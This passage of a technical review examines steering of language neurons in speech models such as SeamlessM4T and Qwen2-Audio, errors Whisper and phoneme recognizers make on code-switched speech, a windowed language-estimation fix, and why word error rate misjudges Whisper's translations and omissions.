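Many neurons could be selective in this trivial way, and they would rank above the useful ones. At later steps, the opening position counts for less in the average, so neurons that respond to the written words can rise in the ranking. The ranking could therefore change between steps 1 and 11 even if the decoder works the same way at both. To check this, a researcher could leave the opening position out of the average, or require a minimum difference between the languages' medians.

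### From speech to text

Nakai and colleagues also changed the neurons they had found using speech while SeamlessM4T repeated written sentences. With neurons from step 11, the average share of tokens in the target script was 81.5% for speech input and 40.3% for text input. Across the eight pairs, the ratio of the text share to the speech share averaged 0.31 for neurons from steps 3 and 5, 0.36 for those from step 6 and 0.49 for those from step 11.

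The ratio varied widely around the average. At step 11, it was 0.81 for Japanese steered toward German but only 0.27 for German steered toward Japanese. For one German sentence about complaints over water quality, the speech output was almost entirely in Chinese, while the text output was still mostly German with some Chinese words mixed in, as in "über die水质" ("about the water quality").

At least some control neurons must therefore affect the output whether the input is speech or writing. The ratio of 0.49 doesn't measure how much of the mechanism is shared, because the written input contains the exact German words, which may make the decoder more likely to copy them whichever neurons the researcher changes. The experiment lacks a comparison with neurons selected during text repetition. If those also reached only 40%, the speech neurons would steer text just as well.

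### What the script count leaves out

Character counts can't distinguish German, French and English, which all use Latin letters, or reliably separate Chinese from Japanese, which share many characters. As a second measure, Nakai and colleagues ran the text classifier fastText on the outputs. The table shows its average probabilities for speech with neurons from step 11.

| Speech | Target | Target script | Probability of target language | Probability of speaker's language |
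|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Japanese | 83% | 71% | 8% |
| German | Chinese | 86% | 73% | 3% |
| French | Japanese | 87% | 40% | 11% |
| French | Chinese | 89% | 58% | 7% |
| Japanese | German | 95% | 73% | 5% |
| Japanese | French | 44% | 14% | 75% |
| Chinese | German | 96% | 75% | 1% |
| Chinese | French | 72% | 54% | 36% |

All the target-language probabilities are lower than the script shares. The largest gap is for French speech steered toward Japanese, where about half the probability goes to languages other than French and Japanese. Some of it may go to Chinese. In the text model Llama 3.1 8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with other languages, mostly with Japanese. Replacing the neurons that the two share made the model worse at predicting text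 in both. If SeamlessM4T is similar, an edit toward Japanese could easily produce Chinese. (The classifier isn't a perfect reference either, because it expects text in a single language and many of these outputs are mixed.)

A script's share of the output also rises when the output starts repeating a word in that script. Suppose the first 20 tokens of a Japanese transcript include four German words, and a fifth German word then repeats 80 times. Latin script makes up 84 of the 100 tokens, although the edit changed only four of the first 20. In a similar real output, a Japanese sentence about pyramid-shaped towers stayed partly Japanese, acquired a few malformed German words and the English word "tower", and then repeated "gebet" ("prayer").

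To address these doubts, the researchers annotated 100 outputs by hand, all from edits between German and Chinese. They labelled each token by its language and by whether it fitted the meaning of the reference. They also judged whether each output had collapsed and, if not, whether it kept the meaning of the sentence. The percentages they report are consistent with ten outputs per condition, so the last two columns of the table give counts.

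| Neurons | Input | Tokens in target language with fitting meaning | Outputs without collapse | Of these, meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 | Speech | 82% | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Step 11 | Speech | 84% | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Random | Speech | 0% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 9 |
| Step 6 | Text | 30% | 7 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Step 11 | Text | 43% | 8 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| Random | Text | 3% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

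For this pair of languages, the annotation shows that most of the new tokens are words of the target language with a suitable meaning, so the neurons don't just switch the alphabet. But only four of the ten speech outputs avoided collapse and kept the meaning, compared with eight of ten after random edits. The annotation doesn't cover French, the target for which the script count and the classifier disagree most in relative terms.

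The neurons seem to affect the language of each word more than the structure of the sentence. Even successful outputs often keep the grammar of the original. In the sentence about water quality, the Chinese verb for "hear" came last, as in German, instead of after the auxiliary. Another German sentence contained "Art und Weise" ("way" or "manner"). The text output translated "Art" with the Chinese word for art in the sense of painting, and the speech output contained "theart", as though the model had mistaken the German word for an English one. In a Chinese text steered toward French, the edit replaced the middle character of a phrase meaning "more and more" with "venir", because that character means "come" on its own.

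The speech was again synthetic, so it is unclear whether the same neurons would work with natural recordings, where hesitations, noise and accents make the encoder's vectors less regular.

### A weaker effect in Qwen2-Audio

The same procedure had much less effect on Qwen2-Audio. For German speech steered toward Chinese, the share of Chinese characters was 30% with neurons from step 1, 32% with those from step 6 and 26% with those from step 11. For French speech steered toward Japanese, the corresponding share was 35% with neurons from step 1 and under 1% with those from later steps. Neurons from later steps are therefore not always more effective, so the pattern in SeamlessM4T may not apply to decoders in general.

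Steering toward Latin script mostly failed. When Chinese speech was steered toward German, 5% to 9% of the output was in Latin script, slightly less than the 10% from editing random neurons. For Japanese text, editing random neurons left over 40% of the output in Latin script. The model often failed to repeat the text in Japanese even without the language edit, so the amount of Latin script is weak evidence of whether steering worked there.

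Transfer from speech to text is much weaker in Qwen2-Audio than in SeamlessM4T in absolute terms, as Nakai and colleagues report, but not in proportion to the effect on speech. With neurons from step 11, steering German toward Chinese gave 26% Chinese characters for speech and 25% for text, a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in SeamlessM4T. For French toward Chinese, the ratios were 0.78 and 0.57. This would fit the much larger overlap between speech and text neurons in Qwen2-Audio, but some of the transfer is spurious. In one case, the script count treated both outputs as complete successes, although the model turned a long German recording into fluent and accurate Chinese but gave only a short, unrelated Chinese phrase for the same sentence as text.

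### What happens in text models

Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, used almost the same method on four chat models, using the top and bottom 1,000 neurons and median values. Their prompts named the answer language, and they measured how often the models answered in a different one. They report an average reduction of 0.83%, but the 48 results in their table average a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. Most of that comes from one model, BLOOMZ, answering in Japanese, where wrong-language answers fell from 72% to 25% on one task and from 85% to 46% on another. The other 46 results average a reduction of 0.8 points. In 13 of the 48 cases, the edit increased the share of wrong-language answers.

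The edit usually raised the probability of tokens in the right language. When Llama 2 wrote Japanese summaries, most of the shifts were upward, but a token from another language often remained more likely. The model always wrote the most likely token, so the output didn't change in those cases. For example, if a Japanese token rose from 10% to 35%, the model would still write an English token at 40%.

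When a model favors a token in the wrong language, one in the right language can rank close behind. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) looked at points where Qwen3-8B was liable to slip into another language. The most likely token was in the wrong language 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. To prevent these slips, the paper blocks tokens from unwanted languages, much as Peng and colleagues restricted Whisper's vocabulary. Blocking is cruder than editing neurons, but it doesn't alter the model's activations.

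The method of changing the neurons also matters. Setting a neuron to a median value holds it constant, so it can no longer respond to differences between words. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) instead added the neuron's average activity for the target language to its current value. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions in 21 languages, without naming a language for the answer. After they switched off the neurons for the question's language, adding produced the target language 55.4% of the time, compared with 42.8% for replacing. If the constant values cause the collapses in SeamlessM4T, adding might also reduce them.

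Language neurons in text models also carry content. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) held such neurons in Llama 3.1 at their average values for Chinese while the model answered questions in Chinese. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10% with neurons selected by one method, but rose to 61% with neurons selected by another. On average, neither method reliably improved results across languages and tasks. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the neurons also help solve the task.

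Xie and colleagues likewise found that their edits changed the meaning of answers, whether or not the language switched. But *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) switched off 1,000 neurons that move a text model's internal representations toward the output language, and some answers came out in another language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese, while still fitting the question.

Different ways of selecting neurons can lead to opposite conclusions. *CRANE* (2026) scores a set of neurons by how much switching them off harms its own language while sparing the others. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that neurons selected by activation entropy (LAPE) scored near zero. Tang and colleagues found, seemingly in contradiction, that removing such neurons hurt each language's own answers most. But they graded freely written answers, while the tests in *CRANE* include multiple-choice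 exams, which a model can answer without writing a sentence in the language. Those exams may therefore miss neurons that matter only for output.

LAPE can also miss important neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found no English neurons whose removal measurably worsened the model's English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared the full range of activation values instead and found English neurons whose removal did, including some that operate at negative values. Average precision, which the speech experiments used, also takes negative values into account.

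A method used on text models could also test whether a control neuron carries content. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) copies activations from a successful translation into a failing one and separates effects that depend on the content from those that don't. In SeamlessM4T, a researcher could copy the control neurons' activity from the transcription of a German sentence into the transcription of an unrelated Chinese one. If the output became German but kept the meaning of the Chinese speech, the neurons would be carrying the language. If words from the German sentence appeared, the neurons would be carrying content as well.

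## Speech that mixes languages or belongs to none the model knows

Many bilingual people change language within a conversation or even a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Whisper's decoder writes only one language token per 30-second segment, so it cannot mark a change within a segment. POWSM and PhoneticXeus are similarly limited because their encoders estimate the language from a long stretch of audio that may contain two languages. Yanuka and colleagues ran all three models on mixed speech without editing any activations, to test whether the errors that steering causes also occur in ordinary use.

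### Whisper on two languages at once

The first test set has 288 recordings from SwitchLingua, a corpus in which bilingual speakers read mixed sentences aloud. Each sentence switches once between English and one other language, which is German, Spanish, French, Italian, Hindi or Korean. The second part is usually shorter and in English. The second set has 300 clips of about eight seconds, each made by joining part of a Fleurs recording in one language to part of a recording in another. These clips are less natural but better balanced, since every language appears equally often in each position and for the same length of time.

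For comparison, the researchers ran Whisper separately on each part of the read sentences. For the spliced clips, they joined each half to a half from another speaker of the same language, so a change of voice or an abrupt cut can't explain the difference. Whisper large-v3 chose the language token itself. Word error rates are fractions, so 0.16 means 16 errors per 100 words.

| | Read sentences | Spliced clips |
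|---|---|---|
| Word error rate without the other language | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Word error rate with both languages | 0.259 | 0.540 |
| Change for the part in the picked language | −0.010 | +0.045 |
| Change for the other part | +0.223 | +0.741 |

Nearly all the extra errors are in the part that is not in the picked language. (The last two rows leave out 14 recordings in each set for which Whisper picked a third language, mostly Urdu for Hindi. The two sound very similar but use different scripts.)

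Whisper wrote nothing for one half of the clip in 218 of the 286 spliced clips (76%). The error rate rises by 0.42 for first halves and 0.36 for second halves, so Whisper isn't simply stopping after the first sentence. The rise is 0.40 in the 200 clips that contain no English, so the problem doesn't depend on English.

Yanuka and colleagues say that in the read sentences, Whisper usually translates the part in the other language into the language it picked. They don't give a count, and the error rates suggest that this can't be true of most recordings. Translation would make nearly every word in that part wrong and raise its error rate by about 0.8, but the actual rise was 0.223. Whisper must have transcribed most words of the other language correctly, and "usually" probably applies only to the parts it failed to transcribe.

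The paper doesn't explain why Whisper translates speech in one set and omits it in the other. One possibility is that a sentence read aloud continues one thought in one voice, so a translation fits well after the text already written. In a spliced clip, the other half is an unrelated sentence from another speaker. Whisper was trained on transcripts from the internet, and some of those probably left out foreign speech of this kind.

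### A blurred estimate or a single choice

These errors could come from either the encoder or the decoder. The encoder might blend the languages, so that the frames of an English phrase look partly French. Or the encoder might represent both languages correctly, but the decoder might write only the language whose token it has picked.

The language probe on Whisper's encoder helps separate the two. In the read sentences, its average score for a part's own language was 0.89 when Whisper processed that part alone and 0.61 when it processed the whole recording. The part's audio was the same both times, so the drop must come from the context. In the spliced clips, the score fell by only 0.11, to 0.88, when the other language was present.

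The spliced clips therefore have the clearer language estimate but lose far more words. Blending in the encoder can't be the main cause of that loss, which leaves the decoder's choice of a single language. Yanuka and colleagues conclude that when the encoder's estimate shifts, this choice causes a whole stretch of speech to be lost. This explanation fits the read sentences better than the spliced clips, where the estimate hardly shifts.

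Both faults may contribute in the read sentences, but averages can't show how much each does. It would help to know whether the recordings with the most blended estimates also lose the most words. The probe reads layer 22 of 32, so later layers could blend the languages further before the decoder receives the vectors.

Translation provides separate evidence that the encoder keeps both languages. *CS-FLEURS* (2025), a collection of mixed speech in many languages, tested how well large-v3 translates such speech into English. On the synthetic recordings, the model translated mixed speech nearly as well as speech in one language, and mixing harmed translation less than transcription. Because the model needs the content of both languages to translate but writes only one, most of that content must reach the decoder, and the difficulty lies in writing two languages. This is harder when the languages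 use different scripts. The average character error rate was three times as high for those pairs as for pairs that share a script.

The decoder can learn to write both languages in mixed speech. According to *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025), the original large-v3 often stays in one language when transcribing mixed Mandarin and English. After fine-tuning, its error rate was 6.6% on one test set, and 10.3% and 14.9% on two sets of conversations. A single language token doesn't prevent the decoder from writing words in another language, so the original model's tendency to stay in one language comes at least partly from its training.

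Running each spliced clip twice, once with each language's token, could show how much of the dropped speech is still available to Whisper's decoder. If Whisper transcribed the German half when given the German token and the Korean half when given the Korean token, the encoder had kept both.

### Phonemes pulled toward the other language

PhoneticXeus has no language token, so its errors on mixed speech show the effect of a blended language estimate when no decoder chooses a language. In one recording that begins in French and continues in English, PhoneticXeus and POWSM transcribed the "r" in "security" as a French "r" when they processed the whole recording, but as an English one when they processed the English part alone.

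Yanuka and colleagues call this phonological interference. They compare unshared phonemes, which are found in only one of the two languages, with phonemes found in both. If the second language only made the recording harder, recall would fall about equally for both. An unshared phoneme counts as lost if the model leaves it out or replaces it with a phoneme of the other language. Each recording's score is the recall for its worse part. The table uses POWSM's CTC output.

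| Model and test set | Unshared recall without the other language | With it | Unshared recall lost | Shared recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoneticXeus, read sentences | 0.645 | 0.138 | 79% | 24% |
| POWSM, read sentences | 0.594 | 0.146 | 75% | 21% |
| PhoneticXeus, spliced clips | 0.582 | 0.396 | 32% | 3% |
| POWSM, spliced clips | 0.639 | 0.180 | 72% | 20% |

These losses are for the language that loses more in each recording, so the average over both parts would be smaller. The two kinds of phoneme are also scored slightly differently, because an unshared phoneme still counts as recalled if the model replaces it with a sound that the other language lacks. With an exact match required for both kinds, recall of unshared phonemes still fell 2.1 to 8.2 times as much as recall of shared ones.

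To check whether unshared phonemes are harder to recognize next to any foreign speech, the researchers again compared each phoneme with itself, next to languages that have it and languages that lack it. In the spliced clips, the odds of writing a phoneme correctly fell by an extra factor of 2.2 in POWSM and 1.3 in PhoneticXeus when the other language lacked it. The factors were around 10 in the steering experiment, but that edit moved the language estimate all the way to the other language, while mixed speech moves it only part of the way.

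Differences in notation don't explain the replacements either. If the model wrote the nearest French symbol for an English "r", it would choose the "y" sound of "yes", which is 1.6 away on a scale of articulation. Instead it writes the French "r", which is 6.9 away. The model seems to substitute the sound that plays the same part in French words, even though people make that sound quite differently. Bilingual speakers also shift their pronunciation near a change of language, but far less. In two studies of spontaneous conversation, the timing of consonants such as "t" moved by 2 to 6 milliseconds.

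A language token can undo much of the interference in POWSM. With the token for "unknown", its decoder lost 0.414 of its unshared recall on the read sentences. The researchers ran each recording under both languages' tokens and took each part from the run with the token for that part's language, which reduced the loss to 0.102. In the spliced clips, the loss fell from 0.445 to 0.248. The decoder must therefore still be receiving much of the evidence for the original sounds. This method works only if the user knows which two languages are spoken and where the change occurs.

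### Languages outside the training data

A recognizer may treat a recording in an unfamiliar language as one of the languages it knows. Yanuka and colleagues tested POWSM and PhoneticXeus on field recordings of 43 languages absent from their training data. They used the probe to assign each new language to whichever of the probe's 16 languages it most resembled inside the model. They counted a phoneme as unshared if the new language had it and the assigned language did not.

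Within each language, the researchers compared the third of recordings that the probe assigned most confidently with the third it assigned least confidently. In the confident third, recall of unshared phonemes was lower by 0.053 in POWSM and 0.060 in PhoneticXeus. Recall of shared phonemes was slightly higher, by 0.015 and 0.029, so poor audio can't explain the result. The drop was about the same for consonants alone, which transcribers write more consistently than vowels.

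The probe assigned 28 or 29 of the 43 languages to Thai. Yanuka and colleagues think this reflects the probe's default for unfamiliar speech more than a real resemblance. The probe has to choose one of 16 languages, although the recognizers learned from more, so a more suitable language may not have been available. For most of the languages tested, "phonemes that the assigned language lacks" therefore means "phonemes that Thai lacks". A probe with more languages could show whether the effect follows the assigned language when that language changes.

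It is also uncertain whether the Thai-like vectors cause the lost phonemes or result from them, because the researchers did not edit the models in this test. The probe reads a late layer in both recognizers, where the vectors already reflect many decisions about sounds. If a model misrecognized a voiced consonant as one that Thai has, that error might make the vectors look more Thai. Moving the recordings' vectors away from the Thai centroid and checking whether the lost phonemes returned would separate the two explanations.

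Whisper can write English when it hears a language for which it has no token. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), in *WaxalNet*, fine-tuned Whisper Small on one such language, Luganda, which is spoken in Uganda, and ran it without a language token. For 124 of 638 test clips, it wrote English text more than three times as long as the correct transcript. Training for fewer steps raised the count to 192, so overfitting is an unlikely cause. Olufemi and colleagues attribute the failure to language identification falling back to English. A version trained on 18 other African languages didn't do this, although it still got most Luganda words wrong.

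### Estimating the language in short windows

If a long context blends the languages, a shorter one should keep them apart. Cutting all the audio into short pieces would also remove context that helps the model recognize sounds and words. Yanuka and colleagues therefore developed windowed language estimation (WLE), which takes only the language coordinates from short pieces and keeps everything else from the whole recording. It works as follows:

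1. The encoder processes the whole recording.
2. It also processes the recording in windows of two seconds, with a new window starting every second.
3. For each frame, the method chooses the window in which that frame is farthest from an edge.
4. At each of the blocks used for steering, it replaces the frame's part in the language subspace with the part from the chosen window.

With h for the vector from the whole recording and h_win for the same frame's vector from the window, the edit is

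new h = h − proj(h) + proj(h_win)

Suppose the first coordinate is positive for English and negative for French, and the second describes the sound. For a frame in an English word after a French phrase, the whole recording might give (−1, 5) and the short window (2, 4). WLE produces (2, 5), which corrects the language but keeps the description of the sound from the full context. A plain sliding window would use (2, 4) and lose that description.

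The user doesn't have to name the languages or mark where they change, but frames near the change remain a problem because their windows can contain both languages. Away from the ends of a recording, this happens for every frame within half a second of the change and for no frame more than 1.5 seconds away.

The table shows how much unshared recall is still lost after each edit, so lower is better. The last row uses the centroid of each frame's true language, which a user would rarely know.

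| Edit | PhoneticXeus, read | POWSM, read | PhoneticXeus, spliced | POWSM, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 | 0.448 | 0.186 | 0.459 |
| WLE | 0.214 | 0.288 | 0.047 | 0.234 |
| Sliding window, all coordinates | 0.202 | 0.153 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| True language of each frame | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.028 | 0.143 |

On the read sentences, WLE removed 58% of the interference in PhoneticXeus and 36% in POWSM. The same edit through a random subspace of equal rank stayed within 0.02 of no edit in both models and both test sets, so the benefit depends on the language directions. (In the speech generator CosyVoice3, a version of WLE removed 34% with windows of fixed length and 69% when the researchers split the input at the change of language.)

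WLE barely harms recognition of speech in one language. On four test sets of such speech, it changed the phone error rate by between −0.32 and +0.14 percentage points, while the sliding window raised it by 0.96 to 3.22 points. Much of the benefit of a long context therefore comes from information outside the language subspace, which WLE does not change.

Comparing WLE with the sliding window also shows how much of the interference passes through the 15 language directions. In PhoneticXeus, WLE achieved over 90% of the sliding window's improvement on both test sets. In POWSM, it achieved only 54% on the read sentences and 60% on the spliced clips, so other directions must also carry interference in that model. Even with the true language of each frame, POWSM lost more unshared than shared phonemes in the spliced clips.

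The subspace must include at least one of the languages in the recording. When the researchers built it from nine languages that were in none of the test pairs, WLE worked no better than it did with random directions. This is one reason WLE failed on the 43 unseen languages. Another is that a recording in a single language gives nearly the same estimate in every window. If the encoder treats the whole recording as Thai, it will probably treat each two-second piece as Thai too, so WLE will replace one Thai estimate with another.

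The paper gives no results for WLE on Whisper. It might help with the read sentences, where the encoder's estimate is blended, but the estimate needs little correction in the spliced clips. Even a perfect estimate at every frame would leave the decoder with one language token for the whole clip. Cutting the audio where the language changes and decoding each part separately avoids this. Whisper's word error rate was 0.16 when the researchers did this with the read sentences, but they used the transcripts to help find the cut.

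### Why evaluations of Whisper disagree

*Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish classes, notes that recognizers may delete, translate or replace words in the less dominant language of mixed speech. Word error rate can't distinguish these errors. Suppose a speaker says "Das Wetter ist heute schön, let's go outside", which has eight words:

| Output | Word error rate | Meaning kept |
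|---|---|---|
| Das Wetter ist heute schön, let's go outside | 0% | Yes |
| The weather is nice today, let's go outside | 63% | Yes |
| Let's go outside | 63% | Only the English part |
| Das Wetter ist heute schön | 38% | Only the German part |

The translation scores worse than the output that drops the English. Whisper can therefore score very poorly or quite well on the same outputs, depending on whether the evaluation compares words or meaning.

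Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *CoSE-E*. Their 1,212 test sentences are synthetic speech about office matters such as payroll and computer support, with English mixed into five other languages or varieties. To measure meaning, they had one language model write three questions about each correct transcript and a second answer them twice, once from the correct transcript and once from the recognizer's output. The last column gives the share of answers that differed. Whisper large-v3-turbo had to detect the language itself.

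| English mixed with | Word error rate | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.161 | 7.3% |
| French | 0.434 | 11.1% |
| Canadian French | 0.535 | 8.9% |
| German | 0.615 | 9.2% |
| Mandarin | 1.494 | 51.5% |

On the German sentences, more than half the words were wrong, but over 90% of the answers stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues report that Whisper was translating instead of transcribing. This is surprising because OpenAI left translation data out of turbo's training, but turbo is a cut-down version of large-v3 and may have kept the behavior from the larger model. Such errors are avoidable in mixed speech, since the best system, Scribe v2 from ElevenLabs, had a word error rate below 0.08 in every set.

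Mandarin is different, because translation alone wouldn't change half the answers, so many outputs must also have lost or changed important details. The length of the output does fit translation into English. The character error rate was 2.5 and the Chinese sentences averaged 45 characters, so an English translation of 100 letters or more would produce an error rate of that size. *MUSCAT* (2026), which uses conversations about science, likewise found that Whisper struggled most with English words in Chinese speech.

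*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested eleven systems on 2,000 short recordings that mix English and Yoruba, a language of West Africa. With its language token set to English, Whisper large-v3 got 36.8% of the English words and 98.9% of the Yoruba words wrong. When Whisper chose the token itself, the error rates were 46.0% for English and 96.6% for Yoruba.

Okocha and Grant's test mainly shows that the stronger systems can't write Yoruba. They get nearly every Yoruba word wrong, with or without English around it. Okocha and Grant emphasize that errors peak at changes into Yoruba, where the first word was wrong 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 53% after a change into English. Because the systems also get nearly all other Yoruba words wrong, this peak is weak evidence that the change itself causes errors.

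This study also found models translating speech instead of transcribing it, but these were audio models that follow written instructions, and the study gives examples instead of counts. The study's automatic scores can't distinguish a translation from a badly misheard sentence, and the human labels meant to do so are not finished. Telling a model not to translate didn't solve the problem. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on 1,000 of the recordings was 139.6% with such an instruction and 103.3% with a plain request for a transcript.

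Some reports are more favorable to Whisper. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, writes that people choose it for Malaysian speech because it can follow a change of language within a clip instead of staying with the first language it detected. The paper reports an error rate of 31.8% for large-v3 on Malaysian speech but doesn't separate clips that change language from those that don't. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) reports a word error rate of only 12.1% for large-v3 with no language specified, even though Whisper detected Māori as the main language. Whisper often spelled out the non-English parts in Latin letters, which may be good enough for a historian who only needs to find a passage.

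Overall error rates can also hide missing speech. *AfriSwitch* (2026) describes a recording that mixes Swahili with another language. Another recognizer, Omnilingual, wrote a fluent sentence but left out everything in the other language. If an otherwise correct transcript omits three words out of thirty, its word error rate is only 10%, and a reader who can't hear the recording may not notice the omission.

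Some of the remaining disagreement may depend on which language Whisper picks. If it picks German for a German sentence with a few English terms, it can write those terms easily, because ordinary German text contains many of them. If it picks English, it has to translate or omit most of the sentence. This could explain why turbo did so much better on Spanish than on German in the office sentences, although about 36% of the words were English in both sets. Recording the language picked for each sentence would show whether turbo chose English more often for the German-English sentences than for the Spanish-English ones.
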